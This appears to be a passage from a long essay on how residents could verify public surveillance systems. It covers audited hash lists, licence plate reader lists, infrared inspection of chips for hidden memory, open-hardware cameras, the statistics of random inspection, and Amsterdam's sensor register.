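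Searching for new images instead of known ones also limits what outsiders could verify. A search for known images uses a list, which someone can approve, publish in blinded form and audit. Detecting new images and grooming requires software that classifies previously unseen content, so there is no list to check.

### Three proofs about a secret list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed three ways for the public to check a system like Apple's. Kulshrestha and Mayer had previously designed such a system.

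*Approval by outside groups.* Named organisations certify the list, and the company proves that it uses that list. Apple's rule about two countries had a similar aim, but users would have had to rely on Apple or an auditor to confirm that Apple had followed it.

The company could prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on the list. Apple's blinded entries would allow a simple version of this proof. For a picture with fingerprint *y*, Apple could publish z = H(y)^α with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same α as in the public number g^α. Anyone could then check that z is not on the blinded list. With modern elliptic-curve cryptography, z and its proof would take up only about 100 bytes.

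Eventual notice means that users learn, after a delay, that their photos were matched by mistake. Otherwise, they might never find out that a stranger had looked at their family photographs.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. They also accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether the list or the company's software can be trusted.

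Teague and Cohney are more sceptical. A proof that a picture is not on the list helps only someone who already knows which picture to ask about, and it does little for a whistleblower, who could attract suspicion just by asking. Proving that the list contains no similar fingerprint is also hard, which matters if the system accepts near matches.

### Who could approve a list of plates

Child-safety organisations in different countries can hold the same images because those images circulate worldwide. A car stolen in Ohio normally appears in only one police report, so a rule that kept only plates from two independent sources would remove most of the entries that police legitimately need.

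An outside body with a reason to refuse could instead approve the kinds of entry that a camera may use. ICE's own approval would be no safeguard against immigration searches, because ICE wants the wider use. In Illinois, which bans immigration searches, the cameras could be set to accept only lists signed by the state attorney general, and attestation could show that the software enforced this rule. In a state whose attorney general supports the searches, the signature would not protect immigrants.

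Police plate lists are also harder to review because they change faster. Apple planned to change its list only with a new version of its operating system, which would have given outside groups time to examine it. Police need to add a plate within hours of a theft or a kidnapping, and an organisation that had to review a new list every day would soon approve them without checking.

An auditor could instead check the entries after they are added. For image lists, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) suggests publishing a root hash of the list, making every search fail unless the list matches that hash, and letting a third party audit the contents. Plate lists would be easier to audit in one respect, because reading a number plate is legal. The auditor could draw a random sample of entries and ask for the theft report or warrant behind each one. This would probably reveal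 a widespread practice of entering plates for ICE under false labels, but it could easily miss a single journalist's car.

Distributing the list securely would also take work. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a design that sends the whole encrypted list to every device, and notes this as a limitation. Flock could avoid sending constant updates to every camera by matching plates on its servers, but residents would then need attestation from the servers.

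### When asking about a plate would warn a suspect

Apple could safely prove that a protest photograph was not on its list, because the answer would not help anyone hide child abuse images. But a car thief who could get the same proof for a plate would know to change the plate once the proof was no longer available. If the police gave proofs only to innocent drivers, anyone they refused could infer that their plate was on the list.

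Hashing the plates does not keep them secret. A modern graphics chip can hash all of the roughly 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits within minutes and compare the results with a published list. A secret number like Apple's α would prevent this, as long as the police did not answer unlimited questions about individual plates.

The proof would be more useful after a delay. The police could publish a commitment to each day's list and, a year later, prove to a driver that a plate had not been on it. An exception for continuing investigations would be reasonable, but a court should decide when it applies, because otherwise the police could extend the delay forever. A newspaper could use the same procedure to check its reporters' cars without learning about other people's.

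Lists of faces are harder to check. Two photographs of the same person do not give identical data, so face recognition looks for entries that are close enough. A proof that a portrait had no exact match would be weak evidence that the system would not flag that person in the street. The police would have to prove that every entry was further from the portrait than the matching threshold, and changing the threshold later would undermine that proof. The person would also have to hand over a good photograph to request this check.

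### Telling people about false matches

Notifying people eventually works fairly well for plate lists. The police can find the registered keeper's address and write once disclosing the alert can no longer harm an investigation. A letter would help a driver stopped because the camera misread one character, and a count of such letters would give the public a measure of the system's errors.

Plate readers cannot wait for 30 matches before raising an alert, because police looking for a stolen car need the first sighting. At Apple's assumed error rate of one in a million, Flock's 20 billion scans a month would produce 20,000 false matches. Officers can catch some of these by comparing the photograph with the list entry before they stop anyone.

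When a face recognition system wrongly flags someone, the police often don't know that person's name. To send a notice, they would have to identify a passer-by who should have remained anonymous, so it would be better to delete the match and publish the number of errors.

Notice of false matches would not help most people on ICE's list, because a match is accurate if the camera reads the plate correctly and ICE entered that plate, even in a city that forbids immigration enforcement. A useful rule for such a city would require delayed notice of every match, including the topic that caused it.

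## Buterin's proposal for public sensors that anyone may take apart

Delayed notices would tell drivers how the police had used a plate list, but residents would still have no right to open the camera. In an essay of September 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving them one. Any device that monitors a public place would have to meet these conditions:

- Its hardware and software are open, and people can verify them.
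- It releases limited data in limited situations and deletes the rest.
- Anyone may pick devices at random and take them apart.

### Drones and the demand for more sensors

Buterin expects drones to make high-tech security unavoidable. If he is right, residents who oppose every new sensor will lose, and would do better to insist on sensors they can inspect. But the threat from drones does not justify general street surveillance, because a drone detector can use radar, microphones or a camera pointed at the sky, none of which has to record faces on the pavement.

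Verifiable sensors could also make people accept more surveillance. A city that can prove its cameras only count people may find it easier to buy more of them. AMS Institute, which researches sensors with the city of Amsterdam, found that officials mainly see transparency as a way to get technology adopted, while residents see it as a starting point for voicing concerns and influencing what the technology is for.

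However, cameras have spread quickly without any such proof. *Het toezicht van de toekomst* (2024) reports that the number of street cameras visible on a two-kilometre walk through Amsterdam rose from ten in 2014 to 30 in 2024. Withholding verification would probably not have stopped this growth. The risk is greatest when a council treats a successful check as a reason to install more sensors, so the council should decide whether a place needs a sensor before anyone discusses how to verify it.

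### Limited data and a small memory

The French list of eight events that software may flag is one way to define "limited situations" in law. But a camera that releases video only in an emergency still has to detect one. Suppose its software makes one decision a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 decisions. A network of 10,000 cameras would then raise about 8,640 false alarms a day. If each alarm released 30 seconds of video, the operator would receive 72 hours of footage a day from scenes with no emergency. Releasing only the place, time and type of event, as the French railway's alerts did, would keep that footage from the operator.

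An inspector can partly check that the device deletes its footage by finding out how much it can store. At 2 megabits a second, a typical rate for compressed video, a 32-gigabyte memory card holds about a day and a half of footage. A device with 6 megabytes of memory holds about 24 seconds, whatever its software does. The inspector also has to look for extra memory inside the chips, and for radios and cables, because the device could still transmit the video.

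### Photographing a chip through its back

A chip's label is poor evidence of what is inside. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, dissolved the packages of memory cards labeled with the same brand and capacity and found very different chips in them. An electron microscope can show a chip's individual transistors, but the process destroys the chip. One X-ray method leaves the chip intact but needs a light source the size of a building, so the owner has to send the chip away and trust whatever comes back.

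Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, presents a cheaper method that works on a chip still attached to its circuit board:

1. **Modify a camera.** The inspector removes the filter that blocks infrared light from an ordinary digital camera and attaches a microscope lens.
2. **Light the chip from behind.** Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Huang uses LEDs at 1,070 nanometres.
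3. **Take the picture.** The light passes through the silicon, bounces off the lowest layer of metal wiring and returns to the camera. At 1,000 nanometres, the silicon may let through 10% of the light, and the camera has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity. That leaves roughly a hundredth of the usual signal, so the exposure takes several seconds.
4. **Compare.** The inspector checks the picture against the published design or a picture of a trusted chip.

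The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Such packages are common in phones because they are small and cheap and shed heat well.

Each pixel in Huang's pictures covers between 1.1 and 1.9 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). That is enough detail to count memory blocks, data converters and connections to the outside, but too coarse to show single logic gates, which are about 0.8 microns tall in a 28-nanometre chip. An attacker can also sabotage a transistor by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which neither infrared light nor an electron microscope would reveal.

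Huang therefore combines the pictures with self-tests, in which the chip processes known data and reports a checksum. A malicious chip could use extra circuitry to fake the right checksum, but if the designers make the checksum depend on enough of the chip's internal state, that circuitry will be large enough to show up in the picture. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, and that smaller circuits would need more.

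Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios blog, May 2026) examines how well infrared imaging finds hidden memory. A chip's maker could add a few kilobytes of memory that stay invisible to software until they receive a secret sequence of commands. Infrared pictures of a 22-nanometre chip rule out an extra memory block, since even the smallest block is far larger than a pixel. They may miss an extra row in an existing block if the attacker can customise the memory at the factory.

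That leaves at most a few dozen bytes of memory, too little for a picture but possibly enough for a cryptographic key or several licence plates at 36 bits each. The attacker would also need to hide the circuitry that uses this memory.

Infrared inspection suits random checks because the inspector can return a device to service if it passes. But leaving the silicon exposed also makes it easier for an operator to attack the chip with a laser. Huang suggests sealing a verified chip in opaque epoxy sprinkled with glitter, which would resist such attacks but also block the next inspector's view. He designed the method for people who want to check the manufacturer's work on devices they own, whereas residents watched by a street camera most need to check its owner.

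### Open chips in 2026

An inspector needs to know what a chip should look like. The chip in Huang's pictures, the Baochip-1x, is unusually open. *Baochip-1x*, another bunniestudios post, explains that anyone can download and simulate the design of every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, the USB circuitry, the voltage regulators and the connection pads. Huang compares these to wires, because data should come out of them the same as it went in. People can test whether it does, but they can't completely rule out a back door.

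The chip comes from an ordinary production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Huang could afford it only because Crossbar, a company designing a security chip, let him add processors of his choice in the unused space. Fully open manufacturing is much less advanced. Factories have published the detailed design rules for some old processes, such as 130 nanometres, which was leading technology more than twenty years ago. Huang estimates that an open chip industry able to make competitive products could take more than a decade to develop.

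Security certification also discourages openness. According to Huang, evaluators may score a chip lower if published source code makes a flaw easier to find, and large customers such as banks insist on certificates. The market for open chips is still tiny. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the fundraising page for a test board containing the chip, shows $37,038 raised by March 2026.

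The Baochip-1x could protect a camera's keys or run a very simple counter. It has 4 megabytes of permanent storage and 2 megabytes of working memory, too little for ResNet-50's 25 million weights. Even with enough memory, its 350 MHz main processor would take at least 11 seconds to run that network on one picture, at one multiplication per cycle. A camera that needs a larger network would have to rely on a closed chip, though an open chip could control what leaves the device.

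### The 310-dollar camera

A 2026 forum post, *Trusted Camera Attestation on Open Hardware*, proposes building an open camera for about $310. Key parts did not yet exist, and the post's author was looking for collaborators.

The camera would use a reprogrammable chip, or FPGA, to run an open processor design and Keystone, an open trusted execution environment. A dedicated circuit would check each frame's destination and block any write outside Keystone's protected memory. A program there would hash the frame, add a sequence number, sign the result and release the frame to ordinary software. Anyone could look up the matching public key on a blockchain.

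Like ProvCam, this camera would sign frames to prove that footage is genuine, but a signature does not limit how the footage is used. The circuit that controls where frames go is more useful for enforcing a purpose limit. If the protected program released only a count and erased the frame, ordinary software would never receive the video.

The post's promise of a camera that requires no trust in a manufacturer is also overstated, because the FPGA is a commercial product with a closed design. An operator could also load an altered circuit into it, and publishing the correct circuit does not show which circuit a particular camera is running.

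### How many cameras to open

Nuclear inspectors can choose among identical detectors before using one, but a city's cameras are already on the street. If a fraction *f* of them are altered and inspectors open *n* at random, the formula for random toll checks gives the approximate chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The result depends heavily on how many cameras the operator alters.

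| Altered cameras out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that opening an altered camera always exposes the alteration. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the chance in the top row falls from 95% to 78%.

Random inspection is good at detecting changes made to many cameras, such as a police force quietly adding face recognition across a district. It is likely to miss a single altered camera, which may be all an operator needs to watch a particular mosque or union office. Residents who suspect a particular camera should therefore be able to have it inspected, in addition to the random checks.

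At 300 inspections a year, inspectors would reach a given camera about once every 33 years. An operator that altered 100 cameras for one month would face only about 25 inspections during that month and would have a 78% chance of escaping detection. Attestation backed by a public software log could expose changes made to the program between inspections, and seals could reveal that someone had opened the housing. Inspectors should also take custody of a camera as soon as they select it, before the operator can restore it.

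If anyone could take down a camera, burglars could do so before a break-in. A dishonest visitor could also plant a part and claim to have found it, or put back a camera that someone else now controlled. A city could instead let anyone request and attend an inspection, with a trained technician opening the camera in front of the operator and an independent witness. A spare unit would take the camera's place during the inspection.

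The cost looks manageable for a large network. If each inspection cost $2,000, including replacement parts, 300 inspections would cost $600,000, or $60 for each of the 10,000 cameras. That is 2% of the $3,000 a year Flock charges per camera. If only one camera had been altered, a 95% chance of finding it would cost $19 million.

### What Amsterdam's residents can check today

A fair draw requires a complete list of cameras, since inspectors cannot draw one they don't know about. Amsterdam has come closer to such a list than most cities. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021), a city ordinance in force since 1 December 2021, requires organisations to report a sensor in a public place at least five days before installing it. They must state which data it collects and report its removal or any change in the data. Wray's *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for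 sensors* (2021) reports that the sensors appear on an online map, which shows each sensor's type, its owner and whether it processes personal data.

The ordinance leaves large gaps because it exempts private individuals, as well as sensors that the authorities use for public order or criminal investigation. A researcher quoted in Gemeente.nu's *Op zoek naar camera’s in Rotterdam* (2026) estimates that the Netherlands has 1.5 to 2 million smart doorbells.

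Amsterdam does not appear to have published figures on how many sensors are missing from the register or how many people consult it. The 2024 walk offers some evidence about city cameras. Their poles carry numbered stickers that lead to the register, where the author easily found that some cameras enforced an environmental zone and others measured travel times. The public-order cameras at a railway station were missing from the register but appeared on another city website. However, 24 of the 30 cameras counted, excluding doorbells, were on the premises of businesses and institutions, and the author had to guess their purpose.

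The register's software has also made errors harder to correct. *iot api*, the project's code page, lists three drawbacks of the reporting form: its underlying system limits what it can do, it gives no immediate warning about incorrect data, and people cannot edit the entries for their own sensors.

Even an accurate register entry can leave out a second use. In 2009 Amsterdam installed 53 plate readers to keep polluting vehicles out of its environmental zone. Police gained access in 2013 for the king's inauguration and went on using the cameras for years to look for stolen cars and suspects. They had never submitted a proper plan justifying this, according to DutchNews' *Amsterdam police used city surveillance cameras without privacy checks* (2019). This came up when the cameras were due for replacement and officials reviewed the arrangement. The city's privacy commission and an outside adviser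 found the access improper, and the city suspended the data feed, as Security Management's *Politie keek onterecht in data van milieucameras* reports. A register entry reading "environmental zone" would have been true throughout, and dismantling a camera might not have revealed the police use, because police received the plates after the cameras had read them.

The legal study *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens* concludes that the reporting duty improves the protection of fundamental rights to a limited extent. Residents can use an entry to find the responsible organisation, ask which data it holds about them and object, but they still depend on its answer.

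Rotterdam has no complete register of cameras. Researchers at Erasmus University are building one with residents, who add cameras to a map through an app called CameraSpotter. The map can include doorbell and shop cameras that an official list omits, but volunteers can only record what they see from the street, and they can't see whether a camera runs AI. In September 2026 the local branch of the D66 party asked the city for an up-to-date public register and asked whether AI was already running on municipal cameras (Dagblad010's *D66* (2026)).

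Signs reach people who would never look up a map. AMS Institute's *Kick off project communication about sensors* describes work with Amsterdam and other partners towards a national standard for signs, with researchers testing the signs on passers-by. A standard sign could make a camera's declared purpose as easy to recognise as a speed limit, but it could not show that the operator keeps to that purpose.

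Freedom-of-information requests can produce more detail, within limits. In September 2025 someone asked Amsterdam about a surveillance camera in the Jan Celestraat. The city said the camera could turn, tilt and zoom, described the break-in attempts and violence that had led to its installation, and linked to the official decision. As an example of such cameras' range, it said one on Dam Square could see the square outside the central station at full zoom in good weather. It refused to give the camera's make and model, citing security, or the direction the camera normally pointed. It also withheld findings about individual cameras as police information. Internal emails show that the exchange took about two weeks (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

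The reply was quick and fairly helpful, but the city withheld the details an inspector would need. Under Buterin's proposal, the make, model and design would be public before the camera went up.

### Skills, rights and money for auditors

Hobbyists can already do part of the work. Huang shows how to turn a cheap USB microscope into an infrared camera that can find extra memory blocks. The sharper pictures in his 2026 posts came from a laboratory with a very expensive laser microscope. A team would also need people who can read circuit boards, extract software and test neural networks. Above all, it would need reference pictures of the correct chips, and Huang hopes that hardware enthusiasts will build a shared collection. In 2023 he was still looking for simple software to measure how well a picture matched its reference.

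Legal rights may be harder to obtain than equipment. In most countries, anyone who unscrews a city's camera risks prosecution for theft or criminal damage. A law would have to give auditors access without advance notice, let them copy and analyse the software, and protect them from trade-secret claims when they publish their findings. It would also have to cover the servers, where Amsterdam's police got their number-plate data. Cameras may film people during an inspection, so auditors would need rules for handling any footage they find.

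Volunteers are unlikely to open 300 cameras a year for long. Huang's research relied partly on a European grant and on donations. The Dutch data protection authority could run inspections, but it is already busy. It received over 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before (van Trigt, 2026, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*). A levy on each registered sensor could pay for the work, provided that the operators paying it could not choose the auditors or, as the Orb's maker did, help decide what an audit leaves out. The levy would also give operators a reason to leave sensors off the register, so the penalty for an unregistered sensor would have to be much higher than the levy.
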